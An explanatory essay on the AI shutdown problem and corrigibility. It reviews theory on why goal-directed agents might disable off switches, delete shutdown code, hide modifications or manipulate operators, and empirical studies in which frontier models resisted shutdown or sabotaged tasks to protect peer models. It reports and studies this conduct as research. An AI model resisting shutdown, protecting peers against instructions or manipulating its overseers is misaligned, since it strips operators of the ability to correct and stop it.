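# Designing an AI that wants its shutdown switch to follow its operators' decisions and does not try to influence them

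## What would the AI want, and why is a built-in off switch not enough?

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable AI that lets the people in charge turn it off. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the aim as an advanced AI that suspends itself safely to disk when someone presses a button, does not object to the button, and does not try to keep anyone from pressing it. Ordinary software easily meets this description, but the aim is difficult to achieve in systems that pursue goals and understand that they cannot reach them while off.

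Suppose an AI runs a building site. It schedules deliveries, steers the cranes and excavators, and writes the software that controls them. Two engineers have a switch that tells the AI to stop. They notice that it has begun to pour a foundation earlier than they expected, and they discuss whether to press the switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced that term for an AI's readiness to accept correction, uses a similar construction project as one of its test cases.

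The engineers are the AI's operators, the people entitled to decide whether it keeps running, and "switch" covers any channel by which they can tell it to shut down. A designer might want the AI to have three properties while they talk:

- **Tracking.** The switch, and the AI's response to it, match what the operators currently decide.
- **Non-influence.** The AI has no motive to raise or lower the chance of a press. Its acts may still change that chance as a side effect, as when a well-laid foundation reassures the engineers.
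- **Orderly suspension.** After a press the AI winds down safely, saves its state to disk, stops, and does nothing further. What counts as safe takes some working out, since a crane may have a beam in the air.

### Goals, and the coffee example

An agent, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions for the sake of their results. Its utility function, U, gives each possible outcome a number, and a higher number means that the agent prefers that outcome. To compare actions the agent takes the utility of every outcome an action might have, weights it by its probability, and adds up the results:

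E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over the outcomes o of action a.

This sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action for which it is largest.

The usual argument for describing a future machine by a utility function, even if nobody ever writes one into it, appeals to consistency. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying for rides around the loop. *AI Alignment*, a 2016 Stanford talk by Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an agent advanced enough to avoid such circular preferences will behave as if it had a consistent utility function. Soares and colleagues adopt the same framework, though they allow that a solution may have to abandon it.

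The best-known illustration of why a machine might disable its off switch comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Conitzer (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. A machine has the goal of fetching coffee. If someone turns it off on the way, no coffee arrives, so disabling the off switch becomes a step in fetching coffee. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and the machine expects a 10 percent chance that someone will press the switch during the trip. Going straight to the kitchen has an expected utility of 0.9. If disabling the switch first removes that risk but adds a 2 percent chance of failing for some other reason, that plan has an expected utility of 0.98, so the machine prefers it. The calculation does not involve fear of death, and Russell thinks the same reasoning holds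 for a machine that cures cancer or computes digits of pi. The reasoning does require the machine to understand that the coffee won't arrive if it is switched off, a condition that the Alignment Forum's entry *no coffee if dead* makes explicit. Experiments would have to show how far existing systems reason or act like this.

### Why the agent removes shutdown code

A shutdown built into the program that gives the machine no choice works for simple systems, as Soares and colleagues acknowledge. It stops working once the agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the switch, talking the operators out of using it, or building new agents that have no switch.

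To explain why shutdown code fails, Arbital's *Utility indifference* starts with an agent that explicitly represents U as its goal and whose code, P, is well suited to achieving U. If this agent gets the chance to rewrite itself, it finds nothing to gain. Its code is *reflectively consistent*, meaning that running the code does not lead the agent to want different code.

Now suppose the programmers change only one thing, adding a function that suspends the agent after someone presses the switch. Call the result P′. The agent still searches for whatever best achieves U, including changes to its own program. The new function will cut its work short whenever someone presses the switch. If the agent models that effect correctly and has a way to edit its code, a version without the function has higher expected utility, so the agent removes it. It may also try to hide what it has done.

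The programmers' mistake was to change the AI's behavior without changing its goal. They need a program P* built around a modified utility function U*, such that an agent maximizing U* wants its code to be P*. For an off switch, the agent must *want* to suspend itself if the operators press the switch. Such an agent would leave the shutdown function alone, and would write one if it found it missing.

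Arbital's picture of an agent deleting lines of code is a simplification. Modern AI systems consist largely of learned numerical parameters that neither people nor the systems can read like a program. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and use "deleting" to mean any way of thwarting the mechanism. The argument depends only on the agent being able to affect whether the mechanism works.

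The same reasoning leads an agent to protect its goals in general. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he judges the pill by his current values, and by those values a future in which he wants to kill people is worse. The entry adds that an agent may want to keep its preferences but lack the skill to rewrite itself without changing them.

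In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this informal argument into theorems and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent values the future. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an act in the world and the policy (the rule for choosing acts) that it will follow from the next step on. They compared three agent designs.

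A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Its best move is to install a function that returns the maximum score in all circumstances. A chess program of this design that discovered a bug giving it access to its own utility function would use the bug and lose interest in chess. An "ignorant" agent predicts its future as if a rewrite would not affect its later choices. It is therefore indifferent between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, and may do itself damage by accident. A "realistic" agent scores the future with its current utility function and takes account of how a rewrite would change its later acts. For this design Everitt and colleagues prove that

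Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where Q₁ is expected utility by the agent's *original* function, h is the history so far, π₁ is the starting policy and π_t is whatever policy the agent has adopted by time t. In words: if the agent starts with an optimal policy, then along the course of events that actually unfolds, every policy it later gives itself serves the original goal equally well. The proof proceeds one step at a time. A replacement policy that would do worse after even one possible observation has a strictly lower expected utility than keeping the present one, so an agent that maximizes expected utility never selects it.

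The theorem assumes that the agent's starting policy is optimal for its goal. Adding a shutdown function generally breaks that assumption, so a realistic agent has something to gain from rewriting itself. Choosing an agent that doesn't account for self-modification won't solve the problem, because ignorant and hedonistic agents can both end up performing arbitrarily badly. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers got the original utility function wrong and want to change it, the realistic agent will resist. Their model assumes that the agent can make any modification at any moment and knows what each one will do. The theorems therefore show what such an agent has reason to do, but not how soon a real system could do it.

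Soares and colleagues think it unpromising to forbid tampering by subtracting utility when the agent blocks the switch, deceives the operators or builds agents without switches. The agent would still gain from whatever the forbidden act would have achieved, so it has a reason to look for some exotic way of influencing the operators that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They object to building a machine that looks for ways to harm its makers, even if the search is bound to fail. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which nobody would do. This is a strong argument against relying on penalties, but it counts less clearly against keeping them as a second safeguard in an agent whose goals already favor leaving the switch alone.

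### Two goals joined by a switch

If the agent must want the shutdown behavior, its utility function has to include it. Soares and colleagues write U_N for the normal goal, which the AI pursues while nobody has pressed the switch, and U_S for the suspend goal, which it pursues afterwards. The simplest way to join them is

U = U_N if there has been no press; U = U_S if there has.

The paper describes U_N as the programmers' first attempt to state what they want. That attempt may be flawed and so shouldn't be trusted, which is why anyone wants a switch. The paper also assumes that someone can specify U_S, but calls that assumption unrealistic.

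An agent that maximizes this combined U has a reason to keep its shutdown function, and to want its sub-agents (the programs, copies and successors it builds or sets running) to respond to the switch, because once the switch is pressed only suspension scores well. This deals with the deletion problem, but it can give the agent a motive to influence whether the switch is pressed. In the Stanford talk's example, a robot scores 1 for a full cauldron if nobody has pressed the switch, and 1 for being safely suspended if somebody has. Because cauldrons leak and suspending is easy, the robot might give itself a 95 percent chance of keeping the cauldron full and a 99.9 percent chance of suspending successfully. It then expects a higher score if the switch is pressed, so it has a motive to press the switch itself or provoke the operators into pressing it. If suspension looked risky, it would have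 a motive to stop them. Soares and colleagues describe an especially dangerous case in which an agent that cannot reach its own switch might deliberately do harm so that its programmers will press it. Much of their paper, including its theorems, is about trying to balance the two goals so that this motive disappears.

### Corrigibility and the five requirements of 2015

Soares and colleagues treat all this as one instance of *corrigibility*, which they define by four conditions. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems or changes itself.

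For the narrower matter of shutdown they ask five things of the utility function U. The table sets each beside the property it serves.

| Requirement on U | Property |
|---|---|
| The agent has an incentive to shut down after a press | Tracking (the AI's response) and orderly suspension |
| It has no incentive to prevent a press | Non-influence |
| It has no incentive to press the switch itself or otherwise cause a press | Non-influence |
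| It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only so far as they also obey shutdown commands | Tracking and orderly suspension, extended to everything the AI has set running |
| In all other respects it maximizes U_N | None of the three directly; this keeps the AI useful |

The requirement about sub-agents addresses a danger that the Stanford talk illustrates with the enchanted brooms in Disney's *Fantasia*. An agent told to fill a cauldron makes more agents with the same task, so that the cauldron is more likely to be filled if something happens to the original. Stopping the original then achieves very little, because the others can continue the task.

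The two lists do not match fully. The 2015 requirements cover how the agent should treat a press of the switch, but not whether the press reflects what the operators have decided, or whether the operators know enough to decide well. Later work partly addresses these gaps. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) credits Carey and Everitt with the further conditions that the agent keep a human informed enough to request shutdown when it would be beneficial, and that the shutdown itself cause no harm. Researchers also disagree about how active the agent should be. Soares and colleagues include repairing a broken switch in their definition, whereas Arbital's *Corrigibility* leaves rebuilding the switch out of the basic specification because operators might prefer an AI that stays passive about its own shutdown. The five requirements are still a common reference point, and *Core Safety Values for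 Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates them as its definition of corrigibility.

The three properties depend on one another. Without tracking, an AI that never lobbies anyone and always suspends cleanly may keep running after its operators have decided to stop it, or stop when nobody decided that it should. Without non-influence, the AI can bring about the decision it then obeys, so the switch no longer gives the operators any control. Without orderly suspension, the AI may drop a beam or leave a copy of itself working elsewhere, even when the operators decided freely and it responded promptly. Operators who know this will hesitate to use the switch.

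Soares and colleagues chose the shutdown button as a small formal model of correction in general, with shutdown as the crudest form. They state twice that they are not trying to fit shutdown buttons to real agents, and nobody in this literature expects the solution to be an actual red button. Yudkowsky and Soares now partly regret the choice. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* they write that the underlying question was how an AI could incorporate one more yes-or-no answer from humans into its preferences without tampering with the answer or removing the mechanism that receives it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a general "shutdown request" and requires compliance only in specified circumstances. Developers' documents are broader still. In the constitution that Askell and Carlsmith drafted for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to undermine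 appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI, which include much more than shutdown.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the utility functions in the model to the frictionless planes in a physics textbook. They argue that a difficulty in the simple case is unlikely to disappear when real-world complications are added. This argument is persuasive to the extent that capable systems choose roughly as expected-utility maximizers do. Some later proposals work by giving up part of that assumption.

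## Would a capable AI interfere with its switch if nothing were done about it?

The coffee machine disables its switch because of one particular goal, but the argument from *instrumental convergence* extends the same reasoning to almost any goal. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to something else. Instrumental goals "converge" when the same means, such as staying in operation or gathering resources, are useful to agents that want quite different things.

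Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes an early version from Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which concerns a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources, though nobody programmed it to. Nick Bostrom generalized the point in 2012. David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the resulting argument as a premise and two conclusions:

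1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it preserved itself.
2. So, for a wide range of final goals and situations, agents are likely to try to preserve themselves.
3. So, for a wide range of final goals and situations, agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

The argument assumes that the agent has no stronger reason to accept shutdown. The phrase "a wide range" is also vague, and several researchers have tried to work out how wide the range is.

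### Counting the goals that favor staying on

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem about reward functions, which give a number to each state an agent can be in. It shows that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Clark stresses that the theorem relies on symmetries in the environment and covers most reward functions, not all.

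For example, suppose the building-site AI can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or keep running and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to a state that the AI can reach only by staying on. The AI therefore does better by staying on under three quarters of the possible goals, although none of them gives survival any value of its own. Turner and colleagues define an agent's "power" as the average value it could attain across many possible goals. An agent that cannot act has no power, which is why *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats avoiding shutdown as part of nearly every definition of power-seeking.

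However, developers train an AI rather than picking its goal at random, and training favors some goals over others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine how much of the result still holds after training. They consider the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every goal under which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the agent's behavior in training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

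Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, from which it cannot get back to any state it saw in training. One available action shuts it down, and it collects the reward of the shutdown state once. The other actions keep it running, and some lead to states that it can visit again and again. Let r_off be the reward of the shutdown state and r_on the reward of one of these repeatable states. The agent discounts the future, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is a little below 1. Let V be the expected number of visits to the repeatable state, discounted in the same way. If the agent cares enough about the future, V is greater than 1. The proof swaps two rewards:

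1. Take any training-compatible goal under which shutting down is best. Then γ · r_off ≥ γ · r_on · V. Since V is greater than 1, r_off must be greater than r_on.
2. Swap the two rewards. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal fits the training record exactly as well as the old one.
3. Under the new goal, the repeatable state yields γ · r_off · V, while shutting down yields only γ · r_on. Shutting down is no longer best.
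4. If there are n such repeatable states, there are n swaps, and each gives a different goal. So for every goal that favors shutdown, at least n others oppose it.

If r_off = 10, r_on = 3 and V = 2, shutdown is worth 10 and staying on is worth 6, ignoring the common factor γ. After the swap, shutdown is worth 3 and staying on is worth 20. If training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1), which is 90 percent for nine repeatable states.

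The proof depends on the repeatable states, because the agent can collect reward repeatedly by continuing to run but only once by shutting down. It also assumes that no reward is negative. If continuing to run could bring repeated losses, shutdown might be the better choice for many more goals. Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative reward among their simplifying assumptions, along with the assumptions that training gives the agent a goal at all and that this goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. Their model also has no operators to request a shutdown, which is simply an option the agent may take. Elliott Thornley's later theorems add a switch that the agent can try to influence.

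These results depend on how one assigns probabilities to goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives an agent randomly selected desires and applies standard decision theory. He finds some bias toward preserving its present desires, toward choices that leave more choices for later, and toward leaving less to chance. The last two can conflict, because an early choice that keeps options open is part of more possible plans, but those plans are less predictable. Gallow says he has no idea which bias is stronger in a particular decision. In a passage that Clark quotes, he would not give "better than even odds" that the agent makes choices that promote its survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds "an element of truth" in the convergence claim but argues that it may have limited predictive value, since one often can't rank an agent's options by power without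 knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. These findings count against reading the theorems as odds for an AI with unknown goals, but they don't affect the coffee machine example, because we know the machine's goal.

### Thorstad's objections

An AI may have many goals, and some of them may give it reasons not to resist shutdown. Thorstad points out that the convergence argument is made for one goal at a time. Surviving may help the AI finish a building, but if it also cares about human preferences and well-being, resisting its operators could set back its goals more than it advances them. Predicting what it will do requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. Using the argument to predict catastrophe is harder still, because the AI would have to resist shutdown even when its own acts were about to destroy most of what people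 value, and that destruction would also frustrate many of the goals it might have.

Clark replies that if the AI's other goal is human welfare, that goal rules out killing everyone, since there would be no welfare left. But it doesn't rule out making sure that the operators never use the switch, because that need not hurt anybody. The AI could leave the switch in place and make itself indispensable, or shape what the operators believe, so that nobody is inclined to press it. Non-influence, in the sense used for the building site, would then fail even though the people are safe and well.

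Clark also considers an AI that counts manipulation as a harm to the people it manipulates. Suppose that 100 overseers control a system serving a million people, and that manipulating an overseer would reduce that person's welfare to zero. If everyone's welfare starts equal, manipulating all 100 would lose one ten-thousandth of the total. An AI that adds up welfare would accept this loss whenever freedom from its overseers' interference let it raise the total by more. The calculation changes if living under an unaccountable system is itself bad for people, because then the whole million lose something. It also changes if the AI expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, since it then has its own reason not to deceive them. Clark accepts that the argument identifies an incentive but not its strength, so it does not predict behavior.

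I think this is a good reply to anyone who relies on benevolence alone. It applies less to an AI that respects people's preferences, if those people don't want anyone to manipulate the overseers. But someone would have to give the AI that goal and make sure the goal had enough weight, which would already be doing something about the switch.

Thorstad argues, against Krakovna and Kramar, that training does constrain behavior in new situations. He imagines a person who finds somebody's pet albino snake unattended. The person could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. Someone who has learned not to steal does not need a separate lesson about albino snakes, so the chance of walking away is higher than one in four. Current AI models likewise learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. A model that has learned to honor shutdown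 requests may therefore honor one in a setting it has never seen. If so, the swapped goals are not all equally likely, and n/(n + 1) does not forecast what the model will do.

I think Thorstad is right about the number, and Krakovna and Kramar themselves ask for work that relaxes the assumption. But the CoinRun agent also learned a general feature, and it was the wrong one. Generalization makes behavior in new situations less arbitrary, but it doesn't guarantee the behavior the trainers intended. An AI could learn in training to stop when asked or to finish the job, and the two may look the same until someone interrupts it. Thorstad himself takes seriously the worry that current training includes little experience of shutdown requests.

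### Interrupting a model in the middle of a task

Researchers can look for this directly by interrupting a language model at work. If it interferes with the shutdown, there are at least three possible explanations:

- **Finishing the task.** The model treats the shutdown as an obstacle to its work. It should then comply once the work is done.
- **Unclear instructions.** The model has orders to do the work and to allow the shutdown, and cannot tell which comes first. It should comply when somebody ranks them.
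- **Self-preservation.** The model values its own continued existence. It should resist even after finishing, and more strongly if the shutdown is permanent.

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of math problems, fetching them one at a time with a command. Partway through, it received a notice that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's account of the results, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials when the instructions did not mention shutdown.

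A Google DeepMind team including Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test in 2025 and reported it in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each wording. The table gives their results beside those Thorstad reports for Grok 4, the most resistant model in the larger study.

| What the user's instructions said about shutdown | Grok 4: resisted (published 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: did not comply at once (2025) |
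|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88–95% (range for Grok 4, o3 and GPT-5) | 93% |
| Allow it | 72% | 16% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% | Not tested |
| It takes priority over every other instruction | 2% | 0% |

The columns measure different things. DeepMind counted any action other than immediately fetching the next problem, including harmless ones such as trying to hand in answers early. The rate still falls in both columns as the wording gets clearer. Less explicit instructions were enough for GPT-5 and o3 than for Grok 4. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced their rates to 0 and 2 percent, respectively.

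Two further DeepMind tests bear on self-preservation. In one, the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, but kept the clear instruction that shutdown came first. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown under the clear wording, with or without the threat of replacement. In the other test, the team used the original, unclarified instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had handed in its answers. All three models complied every time. The tests showed no sign of a strong attachment to existing, which should have appeared in at least one of them, but Google DeepMind acknowledges that they could have missed a weak attachment.

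An attempt to finish the task is harder to separate from confusion about the instructions, because telling the model which instruction takes priority also tells it that the task no longer matters. The most useful evidence is resistance that remains when the wording already settles the conflict. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials after the researchers told it to allow the shutdown even at the task's expense. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a small replication, found that o4-mini, a 2025 model, resisted in about 15 of 100 runs even though its instructions said to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". A learned tendency to finish tasks fits these results better than unclear wording does. Schlatter and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing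 rules, than when it was in the user's message. Even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the highest rate of resistance for any model was 97 percent.

Some of the models may have doubted that the shutdown was real. In 89 percent of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite a warning to allow the shutdown, it wrote in its reasoning that the notice might be part of the puzzle. The 2026 post *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives and nudges in a test can produce striking behavior that reveals little about a model's motives.

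Comments under the DeepMind post debate what follows if finishing the task is the right explanation for the model's behavior. One commenter called this instrumental convergence, because the model works out that a shutdown would stop it from doing its job and acts on that. Explicit instructions can override this reasoning in individual cases, but nobody can list every case in advance. A member of the team answered that "narrow" convergence, tied to the task at hand, explains everything they saw, and that the experiment gives no evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation. Both can be right about the data. Narrow convergence is enough for the coffee machine to disable its switch, though the general kind matters more for predicting whether an AI would resist when it has no task.

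### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) examines shutdowns that threatened another AI rather than the model being tested. The model received a task, such as evaluating the other AI's work, in which following the instructions would lead to that AI's shutdown. It also learned how well the two had worked together before. Nobody asked it to protect the other AI. All eight models that the paper names, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes broke their instructions in ways that protected the other AI. They did so even for partners with a poor record, and more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99 percent.

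To protect the other AI, the models did the task badly or not at all, so the goal of finishing it cannot explain their behavior. Self-preservation doesn't explain it either. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models may be reproducing a human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents or even "something resembling AI solidarity".

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), an independent replication, makes solidarity among AIs a less likely explanation. It replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and across four models the rates for humans and AIs did not differ significantly. The replication confirmed the direction of the original effect on five models but not its size. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published figures by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also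 got different results when they reran it in their unchanged set-up. The replicators had another model classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. In 99 percent of the runs where Kimi misbehaved, that reasoning included both the conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead. This gives little support to the idea that Kimi was confused, though written reasoning need not reveal what caused the behavior, and the replicators leave the cause open.

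The presence of another AI can also change how a model treats its own shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang, 2026) compared models that evaluated themselves with and without another AI in the scenario. With the other AI present, self-preserving behavior rose from 1 to 43 percent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent in Gemini 3 Flash, though some of the four models tested complied fully. A low rate in a test with one model is therefore weak evidence about how that model would behave alongside others.

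Thorstad is right that an AI's other goals can outweigh its reasons to resist shutdown. But in these results, something like concern for others, the sort of goal he had in mind, may have led models to interfere. The 2015 requirement that an AI's sub-agents also obey shutdown commands is harder to meet if the AI is inclined to protect them.

Thorstad also objects to using such experiments as evidence of catastrophic risk. He says that Schlatter and colleagues' work involved no serious harm, that it was a single study of a single task, that most of the remaining trouble came from Grok 4, and that clearer instructions weakened the effect. I think the objection about harm is the strongest, since the behavior of a model trying to finish some math problems is weak evidence of how a model would behave if its operators had warned it of a disaster. The objection about a single study is somewhat weaker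 given the work on protecting other models, though that work measures a different behavior. Thorstad does not expect critics to deny that, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. That claim is much weaker than a prediction of catastrophe, but it still gives a designer a reason to shape the AI's attitude to its switch deliberately.

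## What does it mean for the switch to track the operators' current decisions?

The switch tracks the operators' decisions if what it does, including how the AI responds to it, matches what they have decided. On the building site, tracking fails if the AI keeps running when the two engineers have decided to stop it, or stops when they have not.

| | The AI stops | The AI keeps running |
|---|---|---|
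| **The operators have decided to stop it** | Match | Missed stop: their decision has no effect |
| **The operators have not decided to stop it** | Unauthorized stop: nobody decided on it | Match |

An error can begin at any of several steps between a decision and a stop. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses separate variables for the human's request, the AI's choice whether to obey it, and whether the AI and all its sub-agents have in fact shut down. An AI may choose to obey and still fail to shut down fully, for instance because it earlier built sub-agents that ignore the switch. A human may also pull the plug, which stops the AI whatever it chooses. On the building site, a stuck lever could prevent a stop even if the AI is willing to suspend itself, and a plank falling on the lever could cause an unauthorized stop.

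Carey and Everitt define obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 means that the AI has shut down. The notation do(H = 0) means that someone sets the request from outside, whatever the circumstances would otherwise have produced. The AI must therefore shut down even if the request comes in a situation where nobody would normally make one. A weaker condition, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, rules out only the requests that the AI would actually receive and ignore. An AI that made sure nobody ever asked would meet the weaker condition trivially.

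Obedience in this sense requires only that the AI stop whenever its operators decide it should. An AI that always shuts down is therefore obedient, and Carey and Everitt accept it as safe provided the shutdown itself does no harm. Tracking also requires that the AI not halt when nobody has decided that it should. If it does, concrete hardens in the pump, and anyone who learns what triggers the halt gains some control over the site.

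*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) covers both errors. It uses one variable, a, for the shutdown itself and another, a\*, for the human's willingness to shut the machine down. The machine must never try to block a shutdown when a\* = 1 or cause one when a\* = 0. The 2015 requirements are stricter, since they rule out any incentive to prevent or cause a press, whatever the operators have decided. The conditional rules, like tracking, would allow the AI to catch the plank before it hits the lever, or to press its own switch once the engineers have decided to stop it.

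### Which decision is current?

A decision stays current until the operators withdraw or replace it. Suppose they tell the AI on Friday to work through the weekend without interruption, but on Saturday they notice a crack in the foundation and press the switch. The AI should stop, because Saturday's decision has replaced Friday's. If they had instead scheduled a stop for noon on Sunday and hadn't changed their minds, the AI should stop then without asking again.

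A forecast of the operators' decision is different from a current decision. Suppose the AI is 95 percent sure the engineers will press the switch at three o'clock, when the inspector's report arrives. If it stops at two, it stops before anyone has decided anything, and the engineers may have wanted it to finish the pour first. Relying on a forecast to keep running would be more dangerous. Suppose the engineers press the switch, and the AI is 95 percent sure they will change their minds after reading its explanation. If it keeps running for that reason, it ignores their current decision, and there is a one in twenty chance that they would not have changed their minds. The forecast also comes from the system whose judgment the switch is there to check. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an extreme version, in which an AI works out what it would eventually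 learn about people's preferences, acts on that, and ignores the people in front of it who are waving frantically and saying they made a mistake.

The AI also should not replace its operators' decision with the one wiser operators would make. Suppose an engineer misreads a load table, concludes that the crane is overloaded, and presses the switch. The AI can see the error and knows that a better-informed engineer would have let it continue. It may point this out, but it should still stop. Arbital's *Corrigibility* similarly says that an AI should not work out how its programmers might best correct it and then make that correction on their behalf.

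Carey and Everitt call the alternative *shutdown alignment*. A shutdown-aligned AI stops whenever continuing would be worse for the human than stopping, whether or not the human asks. Their example is a chatbot whose user may or may not value talking to it. One policy does not influence the user's decision and obeys it. Another manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. Both are shutdown aligned, because in their model even the manipulative policy shuts down whenever it should. But if the user comes to care only about whether the chatbot obeys, the manipulative policy has an expected utility of −1, while shutting down would give 0.

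Turner proposed this test, whether an AI would still serve people who changed their minds, and called it *non-obstruction*. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy passes it for every change of mind that leaves the human equally watchful if and only if the policy is obedient and ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever it is needed. They also prove that shutdown alignment requires the AI to obey any request a watchful human would make under three conditions: the AI can shut down reliably and harmlessly, it does not shut down indiscriminately, and it is unsure enough about the human's values that any request might be justified. An AI that is confident it knows better is therefore most likely to disobey while remaining shutdown aligned.

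Carey and Everitt acknowledge that relying on requests requires someone to supervise the AI constantly. If the engineers go home at night, they might prefer an AI that stops by itself when the foundation cracks. Before they leave, they can tell it to stop if it detects a crack, so that it doesn't have to guess what they would want. That instruction is still their current decision while they are away.

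### The jammed switch

An AI with the goal of making the switch match the operators' decision could still treat them badly by manipulating that decision. Suppose the switch has jammed in the unpressed position and the operators want to press it. The AI loses 100 units of utility if the switch doesn't match their decision, 5 if it repairs the switch, and 1 if it talks them out of pressing it. If it repairs the switch, the operators press it and the AI suspends itself, for a total loss of 5. If it talks them out of pressing it, the unpressed switch matches their new decision and the AI loses only 1, so it chooses to do that.

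The AI can make the switch match the engineers' decision by changing either the switch or the decision. A designer could hold the decision fixed by scoring the switch against what the engineers would have decided without the AI's interference. In this example, they would have decided to press.

| What the AI does | Cost, scored against what the engineers want in the end | Cost, scored against what they would have decided without interference |
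|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Repairs the switch | 5 | 5 |
| Talks them out of pressing | 1 | 101 |

Persuasion now lowers the AI's score by 1 and achieves nothing, because the AI still loses the 100 points for a mismatch. The same scoring works if the switch jams in the pressed position, because the AI gains nothing by persuading the engineers that they wanted it to stop.

*Causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, has a similar effect. As Carey and Everitt describe it, the AI evaluates each plan twice, once as if a shutdown request had arrived and once as if none had, and adds the two results. No plan can change whether the request arrives in either evaluation, so the AI gains nothing by talking the engineers out of making one. It does gain by repairing the switch, because that improves the result in the case where they ask. The method does not give the AI a reason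 to inform people properly.

Scoring against the undisturbed decision also means rejecting one of the premises of Thornley's theorems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the premise is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did while it could influence its switch. Together with other premises, this implies that an agent will reliably prevent the switch from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen otherwise. The AI in the example violates the premise because it prefers a history in which the engineers changed their own minds to one in which it changed their minds, even if it is running at the end of both. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this AI, though that doesn't show that the AI is safe.

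The new scoring removes only the motive that came from wanting the switch to match the engineers' decision. Suppose the AI also gains 200 from finishing the foundation, which it can do only if it keeps running. Leaving the switch jammed is then worth 200 − 100 = 100, repairing it is worth −5, and talking the engineers out of the shutdown is worth 99. The AI no longer has a reason to persuade them, but it leaves the switch jammed.

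The undisturbed decision is also hard to define, because it depends on which of the AI's acts are left out when working out what the engineers would have decided. Leaving out everything the AI did removes the foundation it built, and with it the question of whether to stop. Leaving out everything it said removes honest warnings. If the AI reports a crack and the engineers press the switch because of the report, the press counts as a mismatch, since they would have carried on without the report. Leaving out only manipulation requires a definition of manipulation, which is a large problem of its own.

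The scoring rule also needs to specify when the effect of interference ends. Suppose the AI wrongly talks the engineers out of pressing the switch at noon, and by three o'clock they have their own reasons for wanting it to continue. Without the interference, they would have stopped it at noon, but their current decision is to keep it running.

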